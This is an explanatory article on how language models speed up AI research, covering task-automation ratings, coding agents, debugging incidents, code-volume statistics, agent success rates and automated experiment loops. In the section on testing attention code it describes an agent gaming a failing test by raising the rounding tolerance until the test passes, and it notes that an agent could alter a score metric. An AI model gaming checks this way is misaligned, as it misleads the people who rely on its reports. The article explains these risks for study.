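# AI-accelerated AI research: how language models speed up the development of their successors, and what still limits them

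## How a language model is developed and which steps AI can do

AI-accelerated AI research is the use of current language models to help develop the next ones. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, which lets it answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Their staff now give part of the work on each new model to existing models. How much time this saves depends on which parts of the work a model can do and how long people then wait for the rest.

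### One improvement, from idea to release

A researcher might want to reduce the computation that a language model needs for long documents. To produce each token (a short word or part of a word), the model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or some 5 billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. The researcher proposes comparing each token with only the previous 1,000, which cuts the number by a factor of 50, to about 100 million. This saving is certain, but nobody knows in advance how much worse the model will get at using information from 50,000 tokens earlier.

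Variants of this idea are called sparse attention, and they are a realistic example of researchers' work. David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), and one of them had spent at least a month on sparse attention variants.

Somebody then has to write the code to replace the attention mechanism in an existing model, and build an evaluation, which here would test whether the model can still find a fact from early in a long text. Owen's interviewees described having ideas as quick and implementing them as slow, and coding and debugging remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior. The worst bugs raise no error message, so the program runs to the end but produces wrong numbers. Agents first became useful at the coding step. An agent is a language model that works in steps with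 tools, for example by writing code, running it, reading the error and trying again.

Once the code works, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in their attention. This stage is called pre-training. The model predicts the next token of a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. Researchers usually measure the result by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. If the sparse model's loss is nearly as low as the other's and it uses a fraction of the computing power, the idea has passed its first test. The computing power used for such tests is called research compute, which is separate from the power used for final training runs or for serving users. A company has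 a limited amount of it at any moment, so an experiment on attention displaces an experiment on something else.

The result can be hard to interpret. A poor score may come from a bad idea or from bad code. One of Owen's interviewees worried that if an agent reported that a new architecture had failed, it would be unclear whether the architecture was at fault or the agent had made a mistake. A good score can also mislead, for example if the test texts rarely required the model to look back further than 1,000 tokens.

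The next step is to scale up by applying the method to a much larger and more expensive training run. Small models are an imperfect guide, since some gains shrink or vanish as models grow. The opposite also happens. Another interviewee mentioned training methods that had never worked on small models and now worked on large ones. Developers therefore always have incomplete evidence when they decide whether to commit the compute.

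If the method passes its tests, engineers merge it into the code for the main pre-training run, together with other people's changes, any of which may interact with it. After pre-training comes post-training, in which examples, feedback and rewards train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. When the model itself does research, some of its tasks are verifiable, such as making a training program run faster, but others are not, such as judging whether sparse attention deserves a month of a team's time. After further evaluations and safety tests, the company releases the model.

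OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the path into a core training run in much the same way, and adds that a failure at any step can delay the whole loop. An agent that is excellent at one step may therefore shorten the loop very little.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Finding out which steps AI can do requires a list of the steps, and until recently there was no good one. Economists who study automation mostly rely on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That is broad enough to cover nearly everything an AI company does.

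In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a finer list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. They worked from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and arrived at more than sixty tasks in six phases. Their rule for dividing the work was to split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They considered sorting everything by stage of training instead, but writing experiment code, for one, would then have turned up under every stage. The sparse-attention project passes through all six phases:

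| Phase | What it covers | An example task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and compute | Choosing whether cheaper attention deserves the next month of experiments |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Working out which earlier tokens each token should look back at |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the experiment code |
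| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving users | Watching a training run and repairing it when something goes wrong |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside the company | Finding out why the sparse model does worse on long contracts |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the results |

OpenAI has since sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by these phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every kind of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share may understate the models' role in planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes few tokens even when a model makes it alone. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

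The list rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Watching a training run is a useful example because it is easy to picture at every level. As Epoch AI describes it, the job is to monitor runs in progress, catch problems as they emerge and return the run to a healthy state. In pre-training, the loss should fall smoothly. A sudden jump may point to a faulty chip or a bad batch of data, in which case the engineer restarts from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Problems in reinforcement learning are harder to spot early. Microsoft (2026), in a developer blog post on large-scale agent training, describes failures that "emerge gradually, compound quietly" and come to light only when few remedies remain.

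| Rating | What AI contributes | Watching a training run at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An engineer reads the curves alone |
| 1 | Marginal: an occasional convenience that leaves the work as it was | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model writes the plotting script and summarises the logs on request |
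| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls | An agent searches the logs for possible causes of a fault, and the engineer picks the one to test |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves | An agent watches overnight, diagnoses a fault and prepares a restart for the engineer to approve |
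| 5 | Autonomous: does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

In late 2026 this task seems to be at about level 4. OpenAI's agents fail about one training-run check in five, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which is too often for a company to leave an expensive run unattended. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, reports a similar assessment by the model's builders. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. They placed experimentation and monitoring at level 4, along with deployment engineering. They placed the design of model architectures and of learning algorithms at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people have specified and people handle the exceptions. None of the nine rated either kind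 of design above level 3. The two scales differ somewhat, since level 5 in *ZGCM-1* also requires the AI to choose research objectives, whereas Epoch AI rates each task by itself.

All such ratings are opinions. Denain, Kwon and Ho call theirs quite subjective, and their newsletter says that it gives its authors' views, not necessarily the institute's. The data that companies publish are even harder to compare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that OpenAI reports how often agents succeed in each category of task but not how autonomously they work, while Anthropic reports levels of automation but only as totals for the whole company. Anthropic's model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the work, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Such a total doesn't show how the tasks are distributed. If AI leads a quarter of all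 tasks, they may be scattered so that a person still makes decisions in every project, or they may include every task in a few projects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends that companies disclose levels of automation for each category and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

### Faster work and faster progress

A high rating on the scale does not translate directly into better models. Suppose the researcher with the sparse-attention idea used to spend two days of a five-day week writing code and the other three planning, waiting for experiments and reading results. An agent now lets her write code four times faster. Her uplift, meaning how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it, is 4 for coding. Her coding now takes half a day instead of two days, so the week's work takes three and a half days, and her uplift for the whole job is 5 divided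 by 3.5, or about 1.4. Even if coding took no time, her uplift would be only 5 divided by 3, or about 1.7, a limit engineers know as Amdahl's law.

She could fill the spare time by writing more code, but then her code output would overstate what she had gained. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, notes that where other work is a strict bottleneck, a faster coder can add only a limited amount of useful code. In practice, when code takes less effort to write, people try ideas they would once have dropped, including some that aren't worth trying.

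Acceleration is the current rate at which models improve divided by an earlier rate. Suppose everyone at a company codes four times as fast with AI and works 1.4 times as fast overall, but their experiments must wait for the same chips as before, so the company finds better methods only 1.2 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the yearly improvement used to come from software progress, which is improvement with the amount of computing power held fixed, and that the other half, from larger training runs, continues at its old rate. The models then improve 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1 times as fast as they used to, an acceleration of 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the true relation between staff speed and acceleration is in dispute. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, expects a given gain in staff speed to increase overall progress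 a good deal more than Anthropic expects. Acceleration can also come from causes unrelated to AI assistance, such as new chips or more staff.

Neither quantity amounts to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. In the example, a person still had the idea and decided to test it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point.

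The idea that machines could improve machines is much older than language models. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would converse with each other "to sharpen their wits", a remark Owen cites as an early forerunner. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine far surpassing every human at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, since design is one of those activities. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether each generation's gains outpace the growing difficulty of the next step. Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, but in practice AI began helping with research at a much lower level of ability. Epoch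 AI notes that, on some definitions, an explosion could begin well before AI does all of the research, because partial help already speeds up the work.

By Anthropic's account, people wrote the code for the first Claude models themselves. From 2023 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. In 2025 coding agents began to write and edit whole files, and by 2026 agents were also running the code and passing hours of work to other agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems could complete tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and can now complete research and development tasks that take human experts hours to days.

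Only two of the eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected that agents would be able to implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years. Agents could do this after about two years. Some staff at leading companies now delegate all of their coding to AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The people directing it still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

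## Writing code and keeping training runs going

### From a request to a tested change

A researcher who wants to try sparse attention can now ask a coding agent, in ordinary language, to restrict attention to the previous 1,000 tokens and leave the rest of the model alone, instead of writing the code herself. The agent gets a copy of the company's code, usually some standing instructions on how the team writes and tests software, and tools for searching files, changing them and running commands. In the cloud, OpenAI's coding agent runs in an isolated container, which OpenAI describes as "effectively its own computer", with no network access by default. This isolation limits the damage from a mistaken command. An agent that repairs training runs needs access to the machines doing the training, so a company can't isolate it to the same degree.

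The model only produces text. When it writes a command in an agreed format, a surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the text the model is continuing. The model then writes its next command based on that output, and a long task can take hundreds of rounds. For sparse attention, the agent might search the code for every place that computes attention, open those files, replace some lines in one of them and run the tests.

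The tests matter because a mistake in attention code rarely stops the program. Some properties of attention are easy to check. A window of 1,000 tokens covers all of a 900-token text, so the sparse and standard versions must give the same output apart from rounding errors. Changing the last token of a text must not change the model's outputs at any earlier position. If it does, the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict, and it will reach a very low loss without learning anything useful. When a test fails, the agent usually corrects the code, but it may instead make the test pass in the wrong way, for instance by raising the tolerance for rounding errors until the test no longer detects a real difference.

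Once the tests pass, the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. METR (2025) found problems with formatting and general code quality in agents' work, and concluded that the automatic scoring in many benchmarks may overestimate how well agents perform in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a later finding that many changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, would not be merged into a project's main code. At Anthropic, many staff thought in late 2025 that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues'. By mid-2026 they thought it was about equal, though Anthropic adds that its staff don't all agree.

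A person chooses the change, explains what matters about it, redirects the agent when it goes wrong and decides whether the result is good enough. Staff increasingly do this for several agents at once. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 6 to 1 at Anthropic in the same month, counting only agents that people were using interactively. It also describes a new kind of "meta-work", in which employees build tools to see what their agents are doing. Agent hours are hard to compare with human hours, because an agent can finish a day's work in an hour or spend that hour on a dead end.

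### The debugging flag

Engineers also spend a lot of time repairing things that used to work. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, which are programs running on the company's cluster, a large group of connected machines. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster and some text about the problem.

Such cases are hard to diagnose because there are so many possible causes. A training job may start with dozens of environment settings, named values that control things like how chips exchange data, how much memory the job reserves and how much detail it logs. An upgrade can change how the software handles any of them. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, a setting meant to help engineers trace faults. It then reproduced the crash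 reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days of work.

Reproducing the crash was important because crashing jobs that share a flag may also share something else. If switching the flag on makes a healthy job crash, the flag is probably the cause. Testing 60 settings one at a time can take 60 trials, whereas switching off half of the remaining candidates each time would find a single cause in six. But a job often needs many of its settings to run at all, so switching off 30 of them would cause new crashes unrelated to the upgrade. Testing one setting at a time is more reliable, and it is much less of a burden for an agent than for an engineer.

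The incident also suited an agent because the crash was unambiguous and a wrong guess about a setting meant one failed trial. The slow failures of reinforcement learning suit an agent much less, because a run may have to continue for days before anyone can tell whether a repair has worked. Anthropic chose this example itself, presumably because it went well.

Even so, the benefit probably went beyond the days the engineer saved, because everyone who needed results from the crashed jobs had to wait until somebody found the cause. The fix may have been as small as one changed setting, which would barely show up in a count of lines of code.

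### Code share and code volume

Lines of code are easy to count, though, and Anthropic has published its counts.

| Period | Share of code written by Claude | Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Low single-digit percentage | 1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 80% (May) | 8 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 90% (September) | Over 45 times |

Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. The third-quarter figures come from the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before its stock market listing. LeMagIT reported the share in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), and Infobae reported both numbers in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The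 counts themselves are probably sound, because a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing. But the filing is also partly a sales document, and Mowshowitz's close reading of it, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), tells readers to expect familiar company claims repackaged for investors.

It is less clear what these figures include. The May share covers lines merged into production code that Anthropic's tracking system could attribute to Claude. This measure is cautious because the system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90 percent or more when including scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise between May and September may therefore come from a broader definition.

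If Claude wrote 90 percent of 45 times as much code, as the two third-quarter figures imply, the other 10 percent amounts to 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing 4.5 times as much as they used to, so most of that remainder is probably automatically generated code or agents' code that the tracking missed. If so, people write even less by hand than Claude's 90 percent share suggests. By May, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months.

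The volume figures, by contrast, make the gain look too large. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The sparse-attention experiment shows how this can happen. Written by hand, the change might take 200 lines. An agent might need 300, because it repeats code that a person would have reused, and then add 500 lines of tests and 300 for charts. The researcher now has 1,100 lines, five and a half times as many, but still only one experiment. The tests are worth having, but their line count overstates their value. If she dislikes the code and has the agent rewrite it, a simple count of lines may double.

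When code takes less effort to write, people also take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes must have been worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work, since no manager would have assigned someone to these errors for that long. Work of this kind is useful, but counting the hours it would have taken by hand exaggerates its value.

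The jump from 8 to over 45 times within a quarter is the best reason to distrust volume as a measure of productivity. If the two counts used the same method and productivity had kept pace with volume, each engineer would have achieved more than five times as much between July and September as between April and June. No other evidence supports a gain anywhere near that large. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March, their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this was somewhat too high.

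### How often agents succeed

A success rate at least measures whether the agent did what someone wanted. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. The debugging incident was one of these tasks.

Another Claude model judged these cases, and it counted a session as a success only if the agent had clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. That rule is fairly strict, but it covers only the session itself, so bugs that surface later don't count against it. The judge may also overlook the same mistakes as the agent, because both come from the same family of models. Anthropic's staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, which gives the trend some independent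 support. However, people who have come to trust an agent may also check it less.

OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need for them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents completed these shares of tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
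| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Comparing these numbers with Anthropic's 76 percent doesn't show that Claude is the better engineer, because the two companies' staff hand over different work, and the companies divide and judge that work differently.

The rates also vary a lot by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving finished models to users. OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". The low figure may be due to serving code having to be both correct and very fast, on particular chips and under heavy traffic, with some faults appearing only under that traffic. Monitoring mostly means reading logs and comparing them with what a healthy run looks like.

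The 79 percent may overstate how well the agents do, however, because most checks on a training run probably find nothing wrong. If three checks in four concern a healthy run, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 75 percent of the time without catching a single fault. An engineer deciding whether to leave a run to the agent overnight would want to know what share of real faults it catches and what share of its alarms are false.

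For its September report, OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether sessions succeeded, and left out those whose outcome remained uncertain. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the published rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere between 40 and 70 percent. OpenAI used an updated method for its comparison between March and October, so its autumn figures aren't a direct continuation of the September ones.

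OpenAI found in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The agents' total success rate on such tasks was therefore more than twice their success rate without help. A researcher can leave an agent working all night only if it needs no help, because an agent that needs even one answer from her will stop until she returns.

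OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. At the company's own rates, a team that gave its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks would see them succeed in 52 percent of them. If the team learned from experience and moved to three monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would rise to 65.5 percent without any change in the agents. But OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, and if the tasks within each time band have become harder too, the published rise understates the progress. Sorting tasks by estimated time removes only part of the problem, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

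Support requests at OpenAI provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. Researchers there ask other teams for technical support in a main internal channel, and the number of new posts per day has fallen. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers were also running more experiments than before, which should have produced more questions. The most likely explanation is that agents now answer many of those questions. Researchers who accept a wrong answer from an agent don't post either, but a wrong answer usually leaves the experiment broken, so they would soon need to ask again.

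This also saves time for the colleagues who used to answer these questions, although that saving doesn't show up in the researcher's own output. Not everyone is happy about the change, and an Anthropic employee described the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other as a kind of gift economy, and each question that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### More code and more finished software

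Coding agents have also spread far beyond the companies that build them. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the largest code-sharing platform, the share of projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Outside researchers can therefore study how writing code with AI affects software, although most of what they study is ordinary programming, not AI research.

In the best-known experiment, run in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, because developers would otherwise have used it where they expected it to help most, and the comparison would have shown little. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had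 cut it by 20 percent. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, and Anthropic cites METR's work on it as a reason to discount its own March poll.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models and concluded that these models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer gives a reliable figure. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it. A developer might have ten tasks, five of which go four times as fast with an agent and five no faster. If she keeps the first five out of the study, the trial will find no speed-up.

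Working with several agents at once causes a second problem. If three tasks would each take a developer an hour by hand, and she instead runs three agents side by side for an hour, she triples her output. But a trial that times each task from start to finish records an hour for each and again finds no gain. Both problems make the measured effect too small, and METR thinks the true acceleration was probably larger than the one in its raw data. It has been exploring other methods, such as using transcripts of agents' sessions to estimate the time saved.

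METR's trials timed single tasks, so they don't show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. A team could write three times as many changes and still release little more than before if most of the extra changes have little value or are waiting for testing and review. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

Some evidence goes beyond the volume of code. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the result can't be explained by the most productive people adopting the tools first. The company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and the number of closed sales is much harder to inflate than the number of lines of code. However, employees may adopt a tool just when they start work that suits it, which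 could explain some of the rise in their output.

In research, the nearest equivalent of a software release is a method that passes its tests and enters the main training run. Neither company has published a count of such methods. OpenAI does track the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. That number rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew considerably over the same period.

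## Searching for improvements with many small experiments

### The search loop

A researcher can also give an agent a whole series of experiments to run. With sparse attention, she might wonder whether each token should look back at 500, 1,000 or 2,000 others, and whether the model now needs a different learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Theory rarely answers such questions, so somebody has to train a small model for every combination worth trying. An agent can do this with a short loop:

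1. Train the small model as it stands and record its score.
2. Read the code and the results so far, and propose one change.
3. Make the change and train the model again for the same length of time.
4. Measure the new score.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the old code.
6. Go back to step 2.

Several agents can run the loop at once on separate copies of the code, and each can read the others' results before proposing its next change.

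The loop needs a quick test because most changes fail. A failed five-minute training run wastes little time, but a three-week run on thousands of chips is too expensive for trying out speculative changes. The loop also needs a fixed metric that the agent can't alter. Every run must train for the same amount of time, since a small model usually gets better with longer training, and an agent could otherwise raise the score without finding a better method.

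Engineers automated this kind of search long before language models could help. Classical tuning programs use earlier scores to choose new values for hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. These programs can only adjust the numbers that someone has listed for them, whereas an agent can rewrite any line of the training code. An agent can also find out why a run failed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the example of a training run that fails because the updates to the model grow out of control. A program that receives only the bad score may drop the idea, but an agent can find the cause in the logs, correct the settings and rerun the experiment.

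An agent's knowledge helps only if good ideas have something in common. Cunningham (2025) points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if the quality of every idea were an independent random draw, AI wouldn't help at all, and progress would depend entirely on how many ideas people could test. Machine learning clearly has some structure, because a learning rate that is slightly too high usually performs almost as well as the best one. How far this extends to more unusual ideas is less clear.

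### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an early and influential system of this kind. People supply a working program and a way to score it. According to Google Cloud, Google's Gemini models then write variants of the program, and the scores guide the next round. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of promising versions instead of only the best one, so it can return to an approach that did not score best at first.

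A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The overall gain was so much smaller because, judging from these figures, the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing power on average.

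A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system's algorithms as running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. In July 2026, Google opened the system to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). According to a summary on daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models. Google's 1 percent gain was far smaller, probably because its engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training code fast.

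A newer system, TTT-Discover, also keeps training the language model during the search. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that it beat by more than 15 percent the best human versions of a kernel from AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

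In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published autoresearch, a version of the search loop that one person can run. It gives a coding agent the training code for a small language model. The agent may change the model's design, its settings or the training procedure, but each run lasts about five minutes on a single H100, a common AI chip. The score is the model's loss on text it hasn't trained on.

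Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 percent. Karpathy, who had missed these improvements when working on the same code by hand, applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11 percent faster.

Most of the changes were modest. Some adjusted constants in the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how to change the model after each batch. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, another corrected an oversight in attention, where a missing multiplier had left the model's attention too diffuse. Attention gives each earlier token a similarity score and turns the scores into weights with an exponential function. If two scores differ by 1, one token gets about 2.7 (e) times the weight of the other. Multiplying all scores by 3 first raises the ratio to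 about 20 (e³), so the model can concentrate on the tokens that matter. Karpathy said the work was not yet ground-breaking research, and he found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

Since many of these changes only adjust numbers, a classical tuning program might have found them too. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested this on autoresearch with a fixed compute budget. When both sides had to choose from the same list of settings, classical methods consistently beat the language models. Results depended heavily on avoiding settings that made the chip run out of memory, and the language models had trouble keeping track of the search from one trial to the next. Letting them edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, frontier models at the time. Centaur, a hybrid of the two approaches,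 got the best results. It needed a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters to beat every method that used one approach alone.

This result counts against using an agent as an expensive tuning program. But a classical program could have fixed the attention mechanism in Karpathy's model only if someone had already listed the missing multiplier as a setting, and anyone who had thought to do that would probably have added the multiplier themselves.

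### Lucky results

Cunningham and Shetty also mention new random seeds among the changes that worked in autoresearch. A seed is the number from which a training program generates its random choices, such as the model's starting values. Two runs of the same code with different seeds end with slightly different scores, so a new seed can improve a score without improving the method. A loop that keeps every change that improves the score will also keep seeds that scored better by chance.

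Luck can also make ordinary changes look better than they are. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a model that answers 60 percent of test questions correctly. The changes' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the agent runs each change once and picks the one with the highest score, that change will appear to raise accuracy by about 0.79 points, but its expected true gain is only about 0.08.

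The formulas are short if both the effects and the noise follow a normal distribution. Let g be the standard deviation of the true gains, e that of the noise in one run, and r the number of runs per change. The best change then has these expected values:

apparent gain = m × √(g² + e²/r)

true gain = m × g² / √(g² + e²/r)

Here m is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one for each change, and is about 2.51 for 100 changes. The true gain equals the apparent gain multiplied by g² / (g² + e²/r), the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences. With one run per change, this share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or one tenth. With nine runs per change, which takes 900 training runs instead of 100, the noise in the average falls to a third and the share rises to one half. The winner's apparent gain is then about 0.35 points, and its true gain is about 0.18.

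| How the agent spends its runs | Training runs | Apparent gain of the winner | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, one run each | 100 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 900 changes, one run each | 900 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 100 changes, nine runs each | 900 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 100 changes once, then nine fresh runs for each of the ten best | 190 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

With 900 runs to spend, the agent would do better to test 100 changes carefully than 900 changes once each, even though the second plan produces a much more impressive headline result. The two-stage plan in the last row is more efficient still, giving most of the benefit of the careful plan with about a fifth of the compute. In that plan, the agent ignores the first scores when it chooses among the ten finalists, because it picked those ten partly on lucky scores.

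A loop that tests one change after another can reject good changes as well as keep useless ones. Each new change has to beat the current version's recorded score, and if luck raised that score by half a point, a change with a real gain of 0.1 points will usually lose to it. Rerunning the current version with new seeds from time to time helps with both problems.

Karpathy's test on the larger model was a fresh measurement of this kind, since luck in the small runs could not have made a different model train faster. It is good evidence that the 20 changes help as a set, but a few could be useless without anyone noticing, as long as the rest help.

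### Anthropic's speed test

Noise matters much less when the gains are large. Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and tests how fast the model can make it run. The new code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude searches for improvements by repeatedly rewriting the code and timing it, and each measurement uses almost no compute.

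Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists the average speed-ups Anthropic first published. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test for its recent models after finding that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the times. Each new figure is the average of about 30 attempts.

| Claude model | Date of first result | First result | Repeat in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times | 3.95 times |
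| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times | 16.45 times |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times | 30.75 times |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times | 60.81 times |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | – | 69.61 times |

Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold gain. The exact figures for the models are somewhat uncertain. For example, Anthropic's comparison of old and new results lists Mythos Preview's earlier value as 42.42, not 52. Still, every version shows the same steep rise, and a difference in processors can't explain a tenfold gain.

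Speed-ups don't grow in proportion to effort, so Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52 times, compared with a person's 4 times, doesn't show that it is 13 times as good. In another Anthropic test, where the task is to speed up a kernel, Anthropic equates 4 times with one hour of human work, 200 times with eight hours and 300 times with 40 hours. A person's result grows fiftyfold between the first hour and the eighth, then by only half over the next 32 hours. The speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed.

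The result also depends on how long a model keeps working. Opus 4.8 reached 32.64 times in the repeat, compared with its predecessor's 50.67, because it typically stopped after one round of further improvements, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the older model's best. A company could probably close much of the gap by telling the agent to continue.

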